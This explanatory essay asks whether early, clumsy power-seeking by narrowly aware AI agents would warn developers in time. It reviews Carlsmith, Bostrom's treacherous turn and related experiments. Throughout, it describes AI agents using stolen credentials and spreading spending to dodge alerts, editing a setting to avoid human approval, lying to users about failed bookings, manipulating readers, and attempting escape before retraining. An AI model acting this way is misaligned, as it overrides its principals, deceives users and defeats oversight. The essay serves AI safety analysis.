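# Clumsy power-seeking by narrowly aware AI systems as a source of early warning

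## The argument and the terms it uses

Clumsy power-seeking means attempts by AI systems to gain access, resources or freedom from correction that fail because the system misjudges how people will respond. Some writers on AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) expect the first systems that seek power against their designers' intentions to fail in this way. On this view, people would notice and stop the early attempts, and developers would learn that something was wrong while they could still correct it. Other writers expect AI systems to behave well until nobody can stop them. The disagreement matters because a developer who can count on early warnings can safely leave some problems until they show up.

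An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. In an invented example, a battery company assigns an agent to screen four million chemical compounds by Monday, using one cloud-computing account with a spending cap. By Friday night, the agent estimates that it needs three more weeks. In a shared configuration file, it finds login keys for eleven cloud accounts belonging to other teams. It uses them to start six hundred machines and writes a script that restarts any machine that goes down. The screening finishes on Sunday. On Monday morning, someone in finance sees a $190,000 bill and calls the head of engineering. By lunchtime, the engineers have cancelled the keys and switched the agent off.

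Much of the agent's planning was good. It worked out what the keys opened, how many machines it needed, and that a machine going down would slow the work. But it never considered that a person would receive the bill and call about a large enough charge, so it didn't label the machines with a plausible project name or keep each team's extra spending small, though it could have done either.

### Power and misalignment

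Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of goal in a given setting. Examples include money, computing time, passwords, influence over people, and continuing to run. An agent seeks power when it tries to gain or keep such things because they help it reach its goal, whatever that goal is. Carlsmith thinks "options-seeking" might be a less misleading phrase, and it suits the battery agent, whose only goal was to meet its deadline.

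Harmful behaviour need not involve power-seeking. In one of Carlsmith's examples, designers want an AI system to supply electricity to two towns, but during certain storms it supplies only one, and the other may suffer badly. The system is not trying to gain more than it already has, and it will not resist when engineers come to fix it. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted attempts to take the grid away from it.

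A system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its designers did not intend. Carlsmith's definition is narrower, since he requires the fault to lie in the system's objectives. The wider sense is easier to apply from outside. For example, nobody at the battery company could tell on Monday whether the agent had the wrong aim (finish at any cost) or had the right aim but didn't know that other teams' accounts were off limits.

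A system can learn to pursue resources even if its designers do not reward it for doing so. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. The players learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because control of those objects decided who won. He treats this as a rudimentary case. The trainers did not try to discourage the behaviour, and it is unclear how much planning lay behind it.

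### Local and global awareness

To plan for power, a system has to be able to predict what power would do for it. Carlsmith calls this strategic awareness, meaning that the system plans with a model of the world broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. AlphaGo plans well but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the board game Go. A system must also use what it knows about the world when it plans. A language model may be able to explain, when asked, that companies check their cloud spending. But if the same model, running as an agent, does not use that knowledge when deciding whether to borrow an account, we should predict its behaviour as if it lacked the knowledge.

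Carlsmith says strategic awareness "comes in degrees". By his rough test, a fully aware system could answer two questions about as well as people can: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The battery agent would do well on the first question, because more machines would let it finish earlier. To answer the second, it would need a model of people, including who would notice, what they would conclude and whom they would tell. A system could be much better at one question than the other, and the argument about clumsy attempts depends on that gap.

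Local awareness is strategic awareness of nearby gains and obstacles, such as a credential, a server or a scoring program, but not of the wider human response. A system with only local awareness is narrowly aware. Global awareness also covers how developers, the public and governments would notice, interpret and counter an attempt to gain power. The boundary between the two is blurred. For example, an agent might foresee that a monitoring program will flag a strange login, and bypass the program, without realizing that an engineer reads the program's logs every Monday.

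Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an older entry on a website of explanations about AI alignment, describes an agent that understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers whose behaviour it can model, and that it exists in a complicated real world that matters to its goals. The battery agent had some of this understanding, but not of the programmers. Arbital also expects that, by default, an agent will look for ways to prevent shutdown once it grasps that it can take no further actions after its computer is turned off. This doesn't require the agent to understand the people who could turn it off. A contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, a 2020 discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, imagined an even narrower system that tries to take over the world without realising that unplugging its machine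 would stop it.

### The six premises

A clumsy attempt is a bid for power that people notice and stop, or could easily have noticed and stopped, because the system misjudged the response. The argument that such attempts will give early warning has six premises.

1. Local awareness comes before global awareness.
2. Some narrowly aware systems are misaligned and try to gain power.
3. People notice the attempts, and most of the attempts fail.
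4. Observers read the attempts correctly, as misaligned power-seeking.
5. The response reaches the cause of the behaviour.
6. All this happens before misaligned systems with global awareness exist.

If all six hold, developers learn of the problem from systems they can still control and deal with it before they face systems they cannot control. The warning period is the time they have to do this, from the first clumsy attempt to the first misaligned system with global awareness.

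The battery company's case roughly fits the argument through premise 3. Its agent understood how to use keys but not how finance departments work, took what it had no permission to take, and lost it all by lunchtime. Whether the episode serves as a warning depends on how the head of engineering interprets it. She may write it up as a missing spending limit, in which case premise 4 fails. Or she may recognise it as power-seeking and respond by moving the keys out of the shared file. That fix is superficial because it removes the behaviour but leaves in place whatever would lead the agent to use the next set of keys it finds.

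Premise 2 is unusual in that it can fail for a good reason. If developers have aligned their systems well, there will be no attempts and no need for a warning. Carlsmith also allows for a middle case, in which a system has faulty objectives but its training has left it disposed never to consider plans that involve seeking power. He would count that as very good news, though he suspects it is hard to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking something evident from its own model of the world. But the premise can also fail because misaligned systems have learned to wait. An observer who sees no clumsy attempts cannot tell from that alone which of these cases holds.

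Premise 3 requires only that most early attempts to gain power be easy to correct. Carlsmith's example of an easy case is a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. His hard case is a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. A few early attempts could succeed on a small scale without undermining the argument, provided that people find out about them.

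### Where the argument comes from

The argument took shape largely as an answer to a bleaker forecast, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The passage also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which automation spreads with occasional accidents. A driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on innocent people. Investigators blame errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group tests a far more general system in a closed environment. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers release it.

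Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, acts on its own values "without warning or provocation". In the simplest case, the cooperation is strategic, because a weak system with its own aims would be switched off or changed if it didn't seem friendly. Bostrom also describes variants that don't require a long-standing plan. A system that has honestly pleased its sponsor for years may become clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please him more, and then hide the idea until nobody can object. Another system, willing to be shut down if a successor shares its goals, may deliberately malfunction in a way that gives the engineers false confidence in their next design.

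In the strategic version, the chain of six premises fails at the start, because the system understands how humans would respond before it makes any bid for power. Bostrom's story includes many visible failures, but they are failures of competence, and they teach people to trust more capable systems. The faked malfunction is a more serious problem for the argument, because the engineers who examine it would believe they had received exactly the kind of warning that premises 4 and 5 describe. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* uses the name "sordid stumble" for an opposing scenario from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which a system finds human values harder to fake than to hold.

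Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, stated the hopeful view most plainly in 2020, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it "well before the point where it's catastrophic". He expected some early sign that systems' goals were diverging from what people wanted. People would then "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead" with systems that keep failing in such confusing ways, and they would have the warning they need to work on solutions. He was talking about misdirected goals and unreliable behaviour in general, and power-seeking is one form these could take. He added that there were no examples yet. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, still found no public case of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system, so for some time both sides were arguing almost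 entirely from theory.

Garfinkel's version of the argument relies mostly on gradual progress, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that gradual progress could support so much of it. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he argued that if advanced systems closely resemble one another, nearly everything depends on whether the first one is aligned, however slowly capabilities grow. A critic in the same exchange agreed that a sudden jump in capability would mean fewer warnings, but did not accept that similarity between systems produces such a jump.

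Section 6.2 of Carlsmith's report takes a position between those of Bostrom and Garfinkel. It argues that people can correct weak systems more easily, and that these systems are more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, because anticipating correction takes strategic skill. So if misaligned power-seeking is a real tendency, people will plausibly see and correct some of it early. Carlsmith calls these episodes warning shots. They need not do any damage, and researchers may provoke them deliberately in closed test environments. He would rather have them early, when they are easier to contain and leave more time to work out what they imply. He also notes that the most worrying behaviour, acting well in tests while planning to seek power after release, takes a fairly sophisticated system, which suggests that the earliest warnings will concern something milder.

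Carlsmith calls it "overoptimistic" to rely on warning shots, even if capabilities grow slowly. He argues that recognising a problem does not solve it, and that some remedies only cover it up. He also expects more capable systems to foresee which attempts would fail, and so to give fewer warnings whether or not they are better aligned. Finally, he argues that some developers may continue despite fully understanding the risk.

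### Whether warnings occur and whether they suffice

Premises 1 to 3 concern whether clumsy attempts will happen in plain view. The other three concern whether people will understand them, respond well and do so in time. Someone could accept the first three and still think the warnings will achieve very little, which is why Carlsmith can expect warnings without relying on them.

Loose use of "warning shot" makes it easy to confuse the two claims. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, which opened the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as something that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. By that definition, a warning that nobody heeds cannot be a warning shot, and a persuasive book could count as one even if no AI system had done anything. One commenter objected that the bar was so high that COVID-19 would probably fail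 it as a warning about worse pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from August 2026, applies the term to a different range of events, including AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks on power or water supplies, in which the AI may just be doing what a malicious person asked. But it separates the event from its effect. One of its eight criteria for a successful warning is whether the event is likely to happen, and the rest concern whether it would move anyone to useful action in time. The sense that fits the six premises is Carlsmith's, in which a warning shot is visible misaligned power-seeking by a system that people can still correct, whether or not anybody draws the right lesson.

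The two claims can differ widely in probability. Suppose someone gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, given that the earlier ones hold, much as Carlsmith assigns conditional probabilities to the steps of his argument for catastrophe. The probability of visible and mostly unsuccessful attempts, premises 1 to 3, is then about 51 percent, and the probability that all six premises hold is about 26 percent. Multiplying this way slightly understates the argument's probability if it treats a single incident as the only chance to learn. A company that dismisses the first unauthorized use of its accounts as a configuration error may interpret the fourth differently, provided that the fourth comes early enough.

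## Whether systems grasp local gains before they grasp how people respond

Premise 1 is that AI systems learn what they can gain locally before they learn how people would respond. This is somewhat intuitive, because an agent that tries a login key finds out within a second whether it works. The human response may take days, and it comes from people the agent has never dealt with. The best-known argument for early failure, however, starts from the difficulty of pretending.

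### Goertzel's argument and the sordid stumble

Ben Goertzel made that argument in a 2016 article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He imagines a system whose intelligence grows to the human level while people consistently teach it some variety of human values by interacting with it. It has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks such a system will very likely come to hold the values, because holding them is easier to learn than faking them. Human values are a complex set of judgements that depend on one another and on culture, and keeping up lies about them soon gets complicated. He compares the system to people who live in a foreign culture and end up sincerely adopting it.

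This is an argument that the system will turn out well, and the sordid stumble applies the same idea to a system that has turned out badly. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Michaël Trazzi and Stuart Armstrong describe it as the claim that a system without the values people want will reveal this before it can hide it. At first the system knows little about people or their values. As it learns about people, it may start to lie about its aims or abilities, but its early lies are unskilled and people detect them. Very few of the ways it could behave would deceive people successfully, so it would need extraordinary ability to find one on its first attempt.

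Goertzel drew partly on Richard Loosemore, who expected problems to appear even sooner. Loosemore considered an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them on dopamine drips, fully understanding that nobody meant this. He thought a system so ready to ignore what it knew about its instructions would have failed much simpler requests long before. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. But the fault need not be so general. Training can reward a system for stacking blocks correctly and still leave it with the wrong aim in situations it was never trained on.

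Goertzel's conditions fit today's systems poorly. Developers often give agents a lot of computing power to reason with, so these agents have capacity to spare. He also doubted that anyone would build advanced systems purely by reinforcement learning (training by reward), because he thought it too inefficient. Developers now use it on models that have already learned from vast amounts of text.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will behave well in training in order to gain power later, makes a related point. Such a system, which he calls a schemer, has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term aim and keep checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning may hurt its performance, and that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting it under time pressure. But he also notes that schemers and honest systems alike need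 detailed concepts of honesty and human values. If so, a schemer has to do more reasoning but doesn't have to learn a harder subject. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans and trained by standard methods. An argument on LessWrong gives another reason to expect fewer clumsy attempts, which is that many tasks reward a system for becoming more capable but few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has.

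### The newsfeed

Trazzi and Armstrong reply that a system can mislead people without first telling a clumsy lie. They imagine a company that chooses the news for billions of people and is accused of manipulating them. The company promises to show only unbiased stories, and trains a system on stories that readers have labeled biased or unbiased. Because the readers are biased themselves, the system learns to show whatever looks unbiased to them. It misleads people from the start of training, while it is still very simple.

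The company then rewards the system for the labels it collects over a month, so that it plans further ahead. Let *b*(*s*, *w*) be the bias that a reader with beliefs *w* sees in story *s*. The system chooses stories to minimize the expected total of *b* over all readers and the whole month. It can do this by picking stories that suit a reader's present beliefs, or by picking stories that change *w* so that the reader sees less bias in later stories. Nobody at the company intended the second method, but it lowers the total just as well.

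Trazzi and Armstrong think the system could reach that method in four steps.

1. By trial and error, it finds that some readers are easy to satisfy. For example, one blatantly slanted story among twenty others may lead a reader to mark the twenty as unbiased.
2. It finds that certain stories push a reader's beliefs strongly in one direction.
3. It learns to push whole types of reader towards beliefs that make them easy to satisfy. The same trick can work on people with opposite politics if the slanted story is different.
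4. With enough experience, it has a general strategy that works on everyone.

At each step the system gets a little better at what it was already doing, so it makes no blunder that anyone could catch. It could come to hide its abilities in the same way. In the second example, a system secretly writes news summaries until whistleblowers reveal it. Readers feel tricked and give angry feedback. The system then learns to write in a more obviously artificial style, which makes it seem less capable than it is, though it never planned to.

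I think the example answers Goertzel but leaves premise 1 standing.

The newsfeed system is narrowly aware, as the premise expects, because it has no information about the journalists or regulators who might investigate the company. But it does not fail visibly, so the example is a problem for premise 3. The system's narrow awareness also makes it easier to test. A commenter on the post suggested building a test world with toy humans, whom a system could manipulate only in ways that its developers would detect. A system that had drifted into manipulation would manipulate the toy humans too. To avoid detection, it would have to understand what the test was for.

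In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like the newsfeed, repeatedly retraining a small, safety-trained chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward this, it learned to identify them from details in their background and gave everyone else proper advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

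The researchers also let the models reason in a hidden scratchpad. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but most of it was rationalization for whatever behavior training had rewarded. Trazzi and Armstrong had predicted something similar, a system that misleads people without deciding to. Other language models played the users, so the experiment can show that this kind of training produces targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen with real customers.

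### Knowing about people and planning around them

Unlike the newsfeed system, which starts out knowing nothing about people, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about police, courts, audits and public outrage before anyone gives it a task. It can explain how companies react to fraud long before it encounters a particular login key or server. As a claim about knowledge, premise 1 therefore has the order backwards for language models. It can hold only as a claim about planning, since an agent may not use what it knows when it acts.

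Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. In the simplest case, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model writes out the correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to carry it out. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the gap for dangerous actions. They collected 328 transcripts in which an agent had done something risky on a simulated computer task, and made three tests from each. First, a model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered, and judged whether this was risky. Next, it judged the full transcript. Finally, it took over the task just before the risky step.

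The nine models recognised over 98 percent of the risks from the descriptions and 78 percent on average from the transcripts. When they took over the task, they acted safely only 13 percent of the time. The design probably exaggerates the gap. Every description was of a risky action, so a model that always answered yes would have passed the first test. The last test used only situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. Still, more capable models were no better at avoiding the risks they could recognise.

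When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the instructions, the share of safe actions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 16 to 69 percent. The model evidently had much of the knowledge it needed but wasn't using it. That supports premise 1, but it also suggests that the gap could close quickly, since a few lines of instructions closed much of it.

Two studies from 2026 examine where the gap arises. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared when models needed a tool, such as a calculator or search engine, with when they used one. The researchers also checked the models' internal activity for signs that they had recognised the need. Most of the mismatches arose between recognising the need and acting on it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined agents playing poker. In 218 decisions, an agent stated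 the right rule and plausible estimates, then announced a move that didn't follow from them. Nearly all of these moves were too cautious, such as folding when the rule said to raise, though a second model showed a different pattern. Failing to act on knowledge can therefore make an agent too cautious as well as reckless, and an agent that leaves login keys alone might do so because of the same failure rather than good judgement.

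None of these studies tested whether agents plan around other people's reactions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer with a persuasion game. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Revealing everything leads the target to choose the wrong one, so the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, then choose which facts to reveal. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts.

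OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, won 65 percent of these games when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences. When it had to ask about them, it won 6 percent, which was no better than chance. Human players won 22 and 29 percent respectively. In the games that required asking, o3 asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts. It could use information about someone's mind but was bad at finding it out. Moore and colleagues say that weak planning over several steps, or poor memory, could also explain the result.

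o3 did much better when people played the target, succeeding 51 percent of the time without seeing their preferences, compared with 34 percent for human persuaders. People may respond to rhetoric or volunteer information that the program would not have revealed. A system can therefore influence people without planning around what they think, much as the newsfeed does. But persuading someone in a chat is far easier than predicting what a company will do about a $190,000 bill.

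There is reasonable evidence that models up to 2025 knew more about risks and people than they used when acting. There is much less evidence of this for the models of late 2026, and some writers expect local and global awareness to develop together.

### The gain, the checker and the wider response

Researchers usually call a system's understanding of its own position "situational awareness". The term covers three things, which a system could understand to very different degrees. The first is the gain, such as what a key opens or how much faster the work would go with more machines. The second is the immediate checker, meaning the scoring program, test or monitor that decides whether the system's work passes. The third is the wider human response, meaning what developers, customers and governments would do if they found out. Local awareness covers only the first two.

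Most measurements concern the gain and the checker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test in which a model must answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't, so it has to act on a fact about itself. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set harder tasks in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They distinguish knowing facts about one's situation from using them and looking for new ones, and they test the last two. An agent works on a simulated computer where a setting it hasn't been told about, such as a limit on the length of its output, blocks the task. To succeed, it has to find the setting and change it.

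Models from early 2025 passed three of the eleven tasks, where a pass meant succeeding in more than a fifth of attempts. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives a model released that February a success rate of almost 100 percent on three tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently, and uneven results on the others. Older evidence can therefore mislead. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 19 studies and covers systems only up to mid-2025, rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", partly because some tests cannot separate self-knowledge from memorised text.

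One of the tasks that Gemini solved shows how little such tests measure a model's understanding of people. A human must approve the agent's next action every few steps, and the agent can reach its goal only by editing the setting that controls how often this happens. The task represents the reviewer only as a number in a file, so a model could succeed every time without knowing what a reviewer would do after noticing that the approval requests had stopped.

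Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out when the company will take extra precautions with a model, defines situational awareness as the ability to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". Those details could include people, but the definition fits settings and monitors more naturally. *AwarenessBench* (2026) scores social awareness separately, covering abilities such as taking another person's perspective, understanding implied meaning and knowing social customs. These abilities would help a system predict how one engineer might react, but would be of little help in predicting how a company or a government might.

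Models can be quite good at recognising tests, but this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes research in which models distinguished tests from real use, and lists giveaways such as specialised vocabulary, a tool for submitting answers and an oddly formal tone. *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes reasoned that a situation was contrived and then did things its testers didn't want. In some cases the reasoning made this more likely. Gemini tended to treat the situation as a hacking puzzle or a simulation without consequences, and missed that the testers were interested in how it behaved.

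### When a system fools only the checker

Williams and colleagues also trained a booking assistant, which shows that a system can be much more aware of its checker than of people. The assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The lie improved its ratings, which were all that training measured, but a traveller would discover it on arriving at the airport without a ticket. Similarly, the agents in the incidents of July 2026 tried to fool a scoring program but rarely tried to fool people.

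The assistant also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This protects the rating too, but leaves no missing ticket for anyone to discover. The assistant understands people no better in this case than when it lies. Whether anyone notices depends on whether the behaviour leaves evidence outside the rating. A stricter checker may not help, because when the researchers used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the models being trained sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

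The battery company's agent could have fooled a checker in the same way. Suppose the company has an automatic alert for any account that overspends by more than $20,000 in a weekend. The agent finds the rule and spreads its machines evenly over the eleven accounts, so each overspends by about $17,300 and no alert goes off. On Monday, finance adds up the accounts, sees $190,000 and calls the head of engineering as before. But if finance bills each team separately, eleven managers each see a puzzling charge of $17,300, and some may assume their own team spent the money.

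## Why a narrowly aware system would act early and fail

Premise 2 requires some misaligned systems to try for power while they are still weak, and premise 3 requires most of those attempts to fail visibly. But a weak system has more reason than a strong one to hold back, because developers can still catch it, retrain it or switch it off. Premise 2 therefore needs an explanation of why some weak systems would act anyway.

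### When the risk of failure deters an AI

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that a system that would benefit from more power will still compare its best way of getting it with the best thing it could do instead. Writers on AI risk often leave out this comparison when they argue that a capable system will seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. Carlsmith now thinks his own 2021 report somewhat made the same mistake.

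He names four attitudes that affect the comparison. Satisfaction is how much the system likes its best alternative to seeking power. Ambition is how much it values the power, inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing. His example is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, and would then have to move abroad under a new identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms and how she feels about her job, about lying and stealing, and about getting caught.

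Carlsmith does not write this as a formula, but a simple version is easy to state. Let *p* be the system's own estimate of its chance of success, *V* the value it places on succeeding, *F* the value it places on failing, *C* its dislike of the steps involved, and *S* the value of its best alternative. It makes the attempt if

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *S*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*S* + *C* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

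Suppose the battery company's finance team checks spending every day and, if it catches the agent, stops the screening before it finishes. Finishing by Monday is worth 100 to the agent, and losing the machines with nothing finished is worth 0. Using other teams' keys subtracts 10 from either outcome. Telling the engineers that it needs three more weeks is worth 40. The agent will then use the keys only if it thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of finishing. If it knows that finance catches nine such cases in ten, it will report the delay.

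Deterrence of this kind weakens as systems get stronger. The older literature mostly concerned a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and by many routes. Carlsmith points out that such a system could ignore the downside of failing, because it would hardly ever fail, and could probably find a route that its inhibitions allowed. Early systems would be more likely to fail and would have fewer routes, so the risk of failure should deter them more than later ones, provided that they see the risk and care about it.

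Developers can strengthen deterrence by making success less likely or the legitimate alternative more attractive. They could also make failure worse for the system, though Carlsmith urges great care with that on ethical and practical grounds. These measures discourage clumsy attempts along with competent ones, so a developer who deters well should expect fewer warnings.

Some failures, however, barely set the agent back. An agent that tries a login key and gets an error message can go back to its task as before. *F* is then about equal to *S*, and the threshold falls to *C* / (*V* − *S*), which is close to zero for an agent with weak inhibitions. We should therefore expect attempts to be most common where failure sets the agent back least. Unfortunately, these failures often go unnoticed.

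### Four reasons to try anyway

A system may make a premature attempt because it does not foresee the response at all. The battery company's agent, as first described, looks like such a case because it put *p* close to 1 and did nothing to disguise its machines. The sign of this is a lack of concealment, especially where concealment would have been easy.

The same record would fit an agent that foresaw the call from finance and did not care, since the screening was finished by Monday. Deterrence only works on a system that cares what happens after it is caught. Engineers could try to tell these explanations apart by telling a copy of the agent about the billing review and running the task again. If the copy asks for permission, the first agent probably lacked the information or failed to use it. If the copy changes nothing, it may not mind getting caught. If it disguises its machines, it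 is willing to hide what it is doing, which is much worse.

An overconfident system foresees that people will object but expects to get away with it. It hides its actions only partly. For example, an agent might split its spending across eleven accounts but forget that the finance team adds them up. Such concealment is better evidence of misalignment than the actions of a system that did not foresee objections, because a system that hid its actions from the people most likely to object is unlikely to have thought it had permission.

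There is good evidence that language models overestimate their abilities, at least in programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short coding tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident. The researchers then offered the models nine contracts in turn. A correct program earned a dollar, a wrong one lost a dollar, and the model could decline. They chose contracts that a model had an even chance of being able to complete, so accepting all nine would earn nothing on average.

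All the models stayed overconfident even after seeing their own failures, though several, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and earned more as a result. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, and many were risk-averse, turning down contracts that their stated confidence would have justified. They weighed success against failure sensibly but overestimated *p*. This matters for premise 2 because a system can want to avoid failure and still take actions that fail.

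The argument would be stronger if weaker systems were also worse at judging their chances, since the least capable systems would then act most rashly. *Blind Spots* (2026) found this pattern in three models that worked on tasks through a command line. The strongest, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks, while two much smaller models were off by 22 and 38 points. Barkan and colleagues found no such general trend. In their first experiment, Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but models from OpenAI and Meta did not. Neither study asked a model to estimate the chance that people would notice something, which is the estimate that matters most here.

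Overconfidence may also be fairly easy to remove. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models often estimate probabilities well after their initial training on text, and that the later training that turns them into assistants can make those estimates less accurate. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to fix the problem, because an agent that accurately estimates its abilities wastes less time and requests help when it should. Fixing it would also remove one source of early, failed attempts to gain power.

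Fear of replacement or retraining works differently. Suppose an agent has acquired a lasting aim of its own and learns that its developers will retrain it on Friday. It expects to lose the aim if it waits, or if it tries to copy itself elsewhere and gets caught. *S* and *F* are both zero, so the threshold is *C* / *V*. With *V* at 100 and *C* at 1, the threshold is 1 percent, so even a 2 percent chance of escape is worth taking.

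This agent may understand people well enough to predict who will notice, how soon, and what they will do, and still decide that an attempt that will probably fail is better than none. A globally aware system can therefore make a desperate attempt. Such an attempt is not clumsy, because the system misjudged nothing, and by the time it happens the warning period is over. It would still be a very useful warning, since people saw the attempt and stopped it, but if they mistook it for a clumsy one, they would think they had much more time than they did.

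Timing is the best clue that a system acted out of desperation. A desperate system should make its attempt soon after learning that someone plans to replace it, retrain it or shut it down, and the attempt may be well planned even though its odds of success were poor. Several attempts by different systems just after a public scandal would also suggest desperation, because systems that had been waiting might expect a crackdown and act before it came.

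Finally, some agents seek access or resources because they keep going when their task has no legitimate solution. They try the permitted methods first, and when those fail they try others, as agents did in some of the incidents of July 2026. *S* is low for such an agent if its training gave no credit for reporting that a task was impossible, though the agent may reach the forbidden step without comparing anything. Its confidence may also not fall as it works. In a further experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after each step of a long programming task. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they went on, and their confidence rose gradually even on tasks they eventually failed.

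In an attempt of this kind, the agent fails many times in ordinary ways before it takes its first unauthorised step, and it usually stops when the task is done. Observers learn that its training rewarded finishing tasks too much and checking with people too little. They learn much less about whether it would seek power for an aim that outlasts the task. A reasonable test would be to give the agent a solvable version of the task, or an easy way to report that the task is impossible, and see whether it still takes unauthorised steps.

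The causes can overlap. The battery company's agent had both a blind spot about finance and a deadline that no permitted method could meet. An engineer who fixed only the blind spot might get an agent that hides its spending. Any one of the four causes is enough for premise 2, but they support premise 3 to different degrees. An agent that ignores or underestimates the response will tend to get caught because of that mistake, but one that merely refuses to give up might succeed if the forbidden method works and nobody checks.

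### The earliest of many guesses

Even if most misaligned systems were patient and well informed, a single system that acted too soon might give people an early warning. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer titotal, builds a simulation around this point. The title refers to a video of an online game in which one player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed.

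The simulation has a thousand AIs, each secretly planning to take over the world. Each one guesses how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning, say 80 percent. The right answer is 10 years. The guesses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12. Each AI attacks after the number of years it guessed.

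Most of these AIs are good forecasters and would be very dangerous if they carried out their plans. But the first attack people face comes from the AI with the lowest guess. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack most often came at about year 3.8 and never came close to year 10.

The result depends on a standard fact about samples. If *n* guesses are independent and come from a normal distribution, the lowest of them is on average

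mean − *c* × standard deviation,

where *c* depends only on *n*. For 1,000 guesses, *c* is about 3.24, so the first attack comes on average at 10 − 3.24 × 2, or about 3.5 years. This is slightly earlier than 3.8 years because 3.8 is the most common result, and a few extremely early attacks pull the average down.

With fewer AIs, the first attack comes later. It comes at 6.9 years on average with 10 AIs (*c* is about 1.54) and at 8.3 years with 3 AIs (*c* is about 0.85). In titotal's own run with 10 AIs, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years and was almost never adequately prepared. With 3 AIs, he saw a decent chance that the first attack would be on time, and thought it equally likely to be four or more years premature. He slightly overstated the chance of such an early attack, which is about 1 in 15, while the chance that all three AIs guess 10 years or more is 1 in 8.

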